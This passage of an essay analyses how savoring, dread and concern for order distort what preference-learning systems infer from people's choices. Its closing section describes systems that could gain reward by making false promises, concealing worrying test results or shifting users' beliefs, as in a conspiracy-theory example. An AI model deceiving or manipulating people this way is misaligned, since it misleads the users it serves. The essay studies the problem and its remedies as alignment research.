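Suppose, for illustration, that p and δ are both 0.5, the test is free, and the wrong plans lower utility by 0.4 whether the person is healthy or ill.

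| | Anticipation | Life afterward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested and sure of being healthy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Untested and aware of the 50% risk | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Tested | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

False hope gives the highest total, but a person without it should take the test. Oster and colleagues conclude that avoiding the test is "privately optimal" and that others should be wary of accidentally revealing someone's genetic status.

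That conclusion rests on the model's assumptions, because the study didn't measure whether untested people were happier. The correction also weakens the support for it. With these numbers, the model implies that someone with a 50% risk will choose to believe they have no risk, but people with few symptoms judged their risk about right. They made plans similar to those of healthy people, but they may have been hoping for the best without deceiving themselves.

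Even if the model described them correctly, anyone who thinks savoring is good simply because people feel it would have to accept the awkward conclusion that a doctor could benefit an untested patient by lying about the odds. Loewenstein's model similarly implies that a person can gain most by forever postponing a pleasure they sincerely expect to have.

One reply is that false hopes often end in disappointment, which the table leaves out. False hope scores only 0.05 higher than taking the test, and the person has a 50% chance of becoming ill. If the shock of being wrong lowers their well-being by more than 0.1, a tenth of the difference between health and illness, they do better to take the test. Barazzetta's finding that falling short of financial expectations substantially lowers well-being makes such a loss plausible. False fears may instead end in relief, as when an operation hurts less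 than the patient expected. The reply doesn't apply to a false hope that lasts until death, because the person is never disappointed.

False hope also leads to worse decisions. In the table, the hopeful person loses 0.2 on average from wrong plans. The model includes this loss but leaves out harm to other people. Someone with undiagnosed HIV may infect a partner, and in the studies that Oster and colleagues cite, people reduced risky behavior after a positive result but not after a negative one. Oster and colleagues accept that more testing can be better for society in such cases, even if it makes some individuals less happy.

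The remaining reply is that knowing the truth matters in itself. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they wanted, and argued that they would have reason not to plug in, because they care about more than how their lives feel. On this view, a person who dies happily mistaken about their health has still missed something that matters. This reply explains what is wrong with a false hope that lasts until death, but someone who thinks only feelings count cannot use it. The reply also gives the doctor a reason to correct the frightened patient's belief even when silence would cause less distress.

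People can also get some of the benefits of hope without false beliefs if they separate what they picture from what they believe, as in Baucells and Bellezza's model. Someone with a 50% risk of illness can know the odds and still spend most of their time picturing a healthy future. False hope about pleasures is also less tempting in practice than in the model, because expecting good things seems to raise well-being only slightly. If so, most of the benefit of believing in a healthy future may come from not dreading an unhealthy one, and distraction might prevent that dread without a false belief.

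### When a choice deserves respect

Suppose the patient again asks for an earlier, more painful operation. The rival views can agree that the doctor should grant her request if four conditions hold:

- The feeling occurs. She really would suffer during the wait, by enough to outweigh the extra pain.
- The belief behind it is sound. She knows how much the operation will hurt on each date.
- She would keep her choice on reflection.
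- No cheaper relief exists. Reassurance, distraction or treatment for anxiety would not do as much for her at a lower cost.

Each view treats some of these conditions as unnecessary.

| What the view respects | Feeling occurs | Belief is sound | Kept on reflection | No cheaper relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Informed preferences | Rejects | Requires | Requires | Rejects |
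| The sum of feelings | Requires | Rejects | Rejects | Requires |
| The order of events in itself | Rejects | Requires | Requires | Rejects |

Dudley and Mannix's position requires none of the conditions, because the patient's choice is enough. An informed patient may want the operation over with because she dislikes unfinished business, even if she would wait calmly. She may also know that therapy would help but not want it. Someone who values an improving order for its own sake would respect her wish to put the worst part of the month first, which relief from dread would not satisfy.

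If only feelings count, it doesn't matter whether the patient's fear is well founded or whether she would later approve of her choice, unless these affect how she feels. But this view requires a stricter comparison with the alternatives, because choosing extra pain is wasteful if a conversation would have relieved the same dread.

People who think that the question creates the preference will doubt that the reflection condition is met. The patient may give one answer when asked to choose between two dates and another when asked how much extra pain she would accept to avoid the wait. A doctor could ask both questions, preferably on different days, and treat her preference as settled only if the answers agree.

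## What a system that learns from choices can infer

A value learner may have only a record that a patient chose the earlier, more painful operation, whereas a doctor can ask her why. To infer her values from this choice, the system needs an assumption about how people choose. Many systems are built on something close to the discounted utility model. They fit a reward function, a rule that scores each state or action, and treat people as if they were maximizing the discounted sum of the scores. When people savor or dread events, or care about their order, this assumption can produce badly wrong estimates of what they value, even if their choices are sensible.

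### Overvaluing a month's delay

Suppose a person's values follow Loewenstein's model exactly, with the earlier illustrative numbers (r = 0.01, δ = 0.5 and α = 0.05 per day). A learner observes only that the person values a brief pleasure 4.7% more in 3.1 days than at once. If it assumes a constant rate of change and no savoring, it infers that the value grows by about 1.5% a day. It then applies that rate to every other delay:

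| Delay | True value | Learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 3.1 days | 104.7 | 104.7 |
| 10 days | 99.6 | 116 |
| 30 days | 82 | 155 |
| 90 days | 45 | 372 |

The learner estimates that this person values a pleasure delayed by 30 days at 1.55 times the same pleasure now, when the true figure is 0.82. If it scheduled this person's treats, it would delay each one as long as possible. It would also schedule every pain as early as possible, although this person prefers to postpone a pain if they can delay it by more than 9.6 days.

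Loewenstein warned economists about this bias, which he expected to be worst at short delays and for brief, vivid events. He also objected to applying a discount rate from one kind of good to another. His example was a study that estimated people's discount rates from the air conditioners they bought. Buyers pay for the machine all at once but pay for its electricity in monthly bills that include their other electricity costs. They may neglect the cost of running the machine even if they are patient about other things.

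Comparing two distant dates would let a learner infer the discount rate correctly, because in Loewenstein's model savoring adds almost the same proportion to any pleasure more than a couple of weeks away. Between 20 and 30 days, the value falls from 90.2 to 81.6, which matches the true rate of 1% a day. The learner still couldn't infer from this why the person wanted to wait three days.

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, describe the general problem. In their analysis, waiting is worthwhile as long as the reward grows faster than the person discounts it. A choice to wait therefore depends only on the difference between the two rates, so choices alone can't distinguish slower growth from faster discounting. Dread has a similar effect. Suppose someone discounts losses by 5% per unit of time, and each unit of waiting adds dread equal to 2.5% of the loss. At short delays, they appear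 to discount at 2.5%. If the dread equals 7.5% of the loss, the apparent rate is minus 2.5%, and they take the loss at once. Tannira and Bettencourt recommend measuring how rewards change over time separately from how people discount them.

Assuming that the values of different dates add up causes a different error. No set of weights on the dates can fit both of the students' majority answers about when to have the French dinner. A learner that allows for random mistakes will still produce weights, but only by treating one of the answers as a mistake.

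### One choice, several explanations

Someone who puts the French dinner last may savor the wait, enjoy the contrast, want the month to improve for its own sake, or misjudge how either order will feel. A single choice is compatible with all of these explanations.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a model designed to infer people's preferences and errors together, allowing for false beliefs and temptation. In one example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. The model allows for the possibility that the person prefers the café but gives in when the donuts are close. Even when a person chose donuts on two occasions out of three, the model put the probability that they preferred the café at 0.59.

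The model does not include savoring or dread. It divides the value of a delayed reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of discounting, so a delay can never make a pleasure more valuable. If this system observed someone postponing a kiss from a film star, it would presumably infer that the person had made a random error or held a false belief, such as that the star was busy until Saturday.

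*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that adding more kinds of error cannot fully solve the problem. The paper treats behavior as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns goals into actions, including any biases. If the planner can be anything, any reward function fits any behavior. Someone who chooses to get a shock sooner may hate waiting and plan well, or may not mind waiting but mispredict how it will feel. They could even want as much pain and dread as possible but plan so badly that they always choose the option that gives them the least.

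A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the absurd explanation that people want the opposite of what their choices suggest and consistently choose badly, because it is hardly any longer than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, such as which choices count as mistakes, and that it cannot learn these from behavior alone.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that a wrong model of behavior almost always leads to a wrong reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no model of human behavior will ever be completely right, so it is important to know how much damage a small error does. In the example of the delayed pleasure, leaving out savoring worth only about 8% of the pleasure made the learner's value for a 30-day delay almost twice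 the true one.

The problem remains when the person is still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that a system that assumes only that someone's choices eventually become about as good as possible can infer their favorite action in each situation, but not how much they value the others. Such a system could learn that a patient prefers the earlier operation, but not how much extra pain she would accept to have it.

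Watching a person for longer may not help either. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail. Suppose the user notices 90% of successes but mistakes 30% of failures for successes. Two options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time will seem to succeed 78% and 54% of the time. The user will choose exactly like an unbiased person whose options really succeed that often, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two. By analogy, a person who always remembers waits as worse than they were will choose like someone whose waits really are that bad.

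Biechy and colleagues prove that a system can detect strong confirmation bias by making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias dismisses the failures and keeps choosing it. But the proof doesn't cover people who misperceive outcomes at a fixed rate. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) notes that reliable statements from the person and well-founded assumptions that exclude some of the explanations can also help when more observation cannot.

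### Observations that separate the reasons

Four kinds of observation would help a learner find out why someone puts the French dinner last. The predictions in the table are inferences from the theories and assume the person is otherwise impatient.

| Reason for putting it last | French dinner on its own | Order for a friend who won't know the plan | Reports at the time | After learning the facts |
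|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savoring | Delays it | No reason to put it last | Happier during the wait | Keeps the choice |
| Real contrast | Has it sooner | Puts it last | Enjoys it more after the Greek dinner | Keeps the choice |
| Order for its own sake | Has it sooner | Puts it last | Need not differ | Keeps the choice |
| Mistaken forecast | Depends on the forecast | Depends on the forecast | Expected difference is missing | Often drops the choice |

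The easiest comparison is between single events and sequences, and it already suggests that savoring was not the main reason for many of the students. A person can enjoy looking forward to a French dinner whether or not there is also a Greek one. However, this comparison cannot separate contrast from a concern for order.

Surprises remove savoring but leave the other two reasons in place. If someone arranges two dinners for a friend and reveals each restaurant only on the night, the friend can't look forward to the French dinner but can still enjoy it more after a plainer meal. A system could also compare how people feel over a whole month when they know about the dinners in advance and when they don't. The difference would show what anticipation is worth overall, after subtracting any pleasure it takes away from the meal itself, an effect that Baucells and Bellezza's model predicts.

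A system can check whether the expected feelings occur by asking people how they feel during the wait and the meals. It should also ask them beforehand how they expect to feel, because someone who feels no different while waiting may have made a mistake, or may care only about the order and never have expected to feel different.

Last, a system can observe what people choose after an explanation. It might tell someone that, according to their own ratings, they enjoy the French dinner just as much in either order. If contrast was their reason for preferring one order, they should stop caring about the order.

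But an explanation can also teach people what to answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers trained people to compare paths by the "biggest possible final score" and told them whether their practice answers were correct. This makes the answers easier for a system to interpret, because they follow a known rule. But people trained the same way to add up moments would probably answer by adding them up even if they cared about their order. To learn what people value, a system should therefore give them facts about their own feelings without calling any choice correct.

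A system that only has to predict choices can skip all this. But as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, optimizing for people's preferences is not the same as analyzing their welfare, unless there is reason to think the learned reward represents what it is supposed to represent.

### Counting dread twice

A system that learns from choices and also measures feelings directly can count the same feelings twice. In Loewenstein's model, the price a person will pay for a delayed pleasure already includes the savoring, which accounts for 7.8 of the 104.7 units in the example. Suppose a system learns this price, then uses phone prompts to measure the person's happiness during the wait and finds the savoring worth 7.8 units. If it adds the two figures, it gets 112.5 instead of the correct 104.7.

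This can change what the system recommends. The person is indifferent between having the pleasure now and in 9.6 days, but the system adds another 9.2 units for savoring and recommends the delay. It treats any wait of up to about 18.6 days as better than none and puts the best wait at 4.4 days instead of 3.1. If the event is a pain and the system adds measured dread to the amount the person would pay to avoid it, the system recommends having pains sooner when the person would rather put them off.

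Governments could make the same mistake in Happyville, where the $1,000 a year that each resident would pay already includes the value of relief from fear. An analyst who added $1 per resident for each day of fear would count that relief twice, raising the estimated benefits from $1 million to as much as $1.365 million a year.

The remedy is to replace the feeling that people expected with the one they had:

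corrected value = price − expected anticipation + measured anticipation

Suppose the person expected only 5 units of savoring and therefore offered 101.9. Subtracting 5 and adding the measured 7.8 gives 104.7.

To account for anticipation, a system must know how much of it a price already includes, and sometimes the price may include none. Frederick and Loewenstein's participants wanted the worst task first when they chose an order, but their prices showed no such preference. If people ignored the dread they would feel when they set their prices, the system should add it in full. It can find out only by asking them what they took into account or how they expected the wait to feel.

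### Putting expectations into the state

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, usually scores each moment based on the current state. These scores can reflect savoring if the state includes what the person expects. Otherwise, the same Wednesday evening at home would get the same score whether or not the person expected a treat on Saturday.

In the running example, the state would include the number of days, d, until the expected pleasure. The reward for looking forward to it would then be 5 × e^(−0.5d) units a day:

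| Days left | Savoring per day |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.0 |
| Just before | 5.0 |

If the system discounts these rewards at 1% a day, adds them up over 3.1 days and includes the pleasure itself, it gets 104.7, the true value. It can therefore keep an additive reward function. Kahneman and colleagues similarly apply separability to feelings but not to events.

A similar change works for memory and contrast, if the state records what has already happened. The system can represent a concern for order by recording how good each period was and giving a reward at the end for improvement. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the most general version, which puts the whole history in the state.

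Alternatively, a system can score an entire trajectory, meaning everything that happens and everything the system does from start to finish, instead of scoring each moment. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) uses this kind of reward, so the best action at any point may depend on what came before. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also allows people to value trajectories in ways that do not break down into separate steps.

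Adding expectations makes the state much larger. If ten possible treats can each be unscheduled or fall on any of the next 30 days, there are 31¹⁰ combinations, or about 820 trillion. Many are so similar that a system could treat them alike, so the problem may be manageable.

People's expectations are harder to infer. The state has to include their beliefs, which may differ from what is scheduled. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why choices alone do not reveal beliefs, rewards and the discount factor together. By their count, behavior in a problem with ten states and two actions provides 10 independent numbers, but a full explanation of that behavior requires 211.

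Economists often close this gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It seems especially doubtful for dread, since fear often comes from overestimating the danger.

Two patients would both accept a pain of 104 today to avoid a pain of 100 in 3.1 days. One knows how much the later procedure will hurt but would dread the wait. The other would wait calmly but wrongly expects the later pain to be 8% worse than it will be. A system that assumes both have accurate beliefs will infer that both dread waiting and offer them the earlier appointment. That helps the first patient, but the second only needs to be told how much the later procedure will hurt. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns of the same kind of error.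 When a model leaves out part of the state, the reward function it learns can reflect people's beliefs as well as their preferences.

Rawat and Rust point out that two reward functions can explain the same behavior equally well but make different predictions in a new situation. The system can use such a situation to test them. Once both patients know how much the procedure will hurt, only the first still wants the early appointment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards, apart from a constant.

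Knowing someone's goal also helps reveal their beliefs. In another study, researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about their serves by assuming the players simply wanted to win the game. Dread is harder to analyze this way, because nobody knows beforehand how bad a night of worry is compared with a minute of pain.

### Learning from whole trajectories

People can also teach a system by comparing two trajectories, such as two video clips of a robot. The usual method assumes that they add up the rewards in each clip and tend to choose the higher total:

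probability of choosing A = e^(total for A) / (e^(total for A) + e^(total for B))

Kahneman and colleagues' cold-water experiment shows how this can fail. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the longer trial, which added 30 seconds in slightly warmer water. For the formula to give a probability of 22/32, the longer trial's total reward must be higher by the natural logarithm of 22/10, or about 0.79. The learner therefore assigns a positive reward to the extra 30 seconds of pain. If it assumed that reward depended only on temperature, it would assign a reward of about 95 to an hour in that water.

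Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, dropped the assumption that people judge a sequence by adding up its moments with equal weight. In their model, the reward at each moment can depend on what came before, and some moments count more than others. They cite Kahneman's work on people's sensitivity to remarkable moments as one reason for the change.

They then used real people's comparisons to train simulated robots. In maze tasks, robots trained with the new model scored an average of 49, compared with 20 for those trained with the standard additive model and 59 for those that received the true reward. The new model's advantage over the additive model was much smaller for robot arms, with scores of 75 and 73.

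The new model was therefore often better at learning what the raters wanted done. But its weights do not show whether a moment mattered more to people or was only easier to remember. It could probably fit the students' choices, and so reproduce their memory error, by giving the first minute in the water less weight when a milder ending followed.

Some recent methods use the peak-end rule deliberately. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) tests the assumption that people step in to correct a system after the value they see in its behavior has peaked and then fallen. *PREFAB* (2026) draws on the rule to save people effort in labeling their own emotions. It asks them about selected moments instead of the whole experience. Both ideas are reasonable for predicting what people will say, but as measures of well-being they could miss hours of mild distress with no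 clear peak.

A system may learn biased values even from unbiased ratings, because its training can add a bias. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) reports that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning can overestimate the value of experiences with a high peak, much as people do, unless the training method corrects for it.

Raters can also have a good reason to reward a good ending. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as adding the rewards in a clip to the value they expect afterward. A clip that ends with a robot next to its goal is promising, even if little has happened. Similarly, people who prefer a salary that ends high may expect it to keep rising. A learner that corrected for every preference for good endings would discard these forecasts. Telling raters what happens next could help separate forecasts from errors of memory. If raters still favored the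 good ending when told that nothing followed it, a forecast would be an unlikely explanation.

Asking raters for their reasons can also help. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons between clips do not determine the reward at each step, and collects raters' reasons as additional evidence. These reasons may be rationalizations, but a rater who says that a clip "looked likely to succeed" has at least given the system a hypothesis to test.

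### Promising pleasures instead of providing them

Once a person's expectations are part of the state, a system can earn reward by changing them. For example, it can book a concert or just tell the person that a concert is likely.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can influence how people evaluate what happens to them. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would like them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100, and each one after that scores +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him whenever it has more than two steps to act.

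In their model, influence can change people's beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences, so the same reasoning should apply to savoring. Under Loewenstein's model, endless postponement is best when the person believes each new date, so a system that maximized felt utility would keep making promises. Even a single false promise of a treat in 3.1 days brings savoring worth 7.8 units, so making it raises felt utility unless the disappointment on the day exceeds about 8 units. Training could produce this behavior without any intention to deceive, by favoring whatever messages came before high ratings.

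If the differences that Dawson and Johnson found are causal, a system would gain about six times as much reward by concealing an expected loss as by inventing an expected gain. A health assistant that learned from its users' moods might therefore put off mentioning a worrying test result.

Businesses can face similar incentives. *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (2024) models a news outlet that chooses what to report and how to explain it so that consumers enjoy looking ahead. In one of the cases it analyzes, the outlet can do no better than to provide complete information and the true narrative. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a related problem in recommender systems, which can benefit from shifting users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

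One response is to ask for ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) has people, or a language model standing in for them, rate a chatbot's advice after seeing real or simulated outcomes, so the ratings no longer depend on predicting those outcomes. This should discourage false promises, since people are unlikely to rate a promise highly once they have seen it broken. But later ratings rely on memory, so a system could still raise its ratings with a pleasant ending, and the ratings might leave out anticipation that people enjoyed and then forgot.

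Another approach is to judge everything by the person's original outlook. Carroll and colleagues show that this can lock in whatever people wanted or believed at the start. If a patient began with an exaggerated fear of surgery, the system would keep acting on that fear even after she learned it was exaggerated. They also find that adding people's beliefs and emotions to the state does not settle which outlook should count when the original and later ones disagree.

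A third response is to restrict what the system may do. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would let a system pursue its estimate of people's well-being only within limits on how far it may shift their preferences and beliefs. These limits are hard to set. A ban on changing a patient's expectations, for example, would stop the system from telling her when her operation is. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each one either allowed influence that people would not want or was so cautious that doing nothing was often best.

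A narrower rule would give the system no credit for savoring or relief that depends on a false belief. That would remove the reward for inventing a concert, but the system could still choose when to mention a real one. It could instead ask people how much notice they want, as Baucells and Bellezza did for weddings and dinners, and follow their answers even when telling them on a different date would make them happier.
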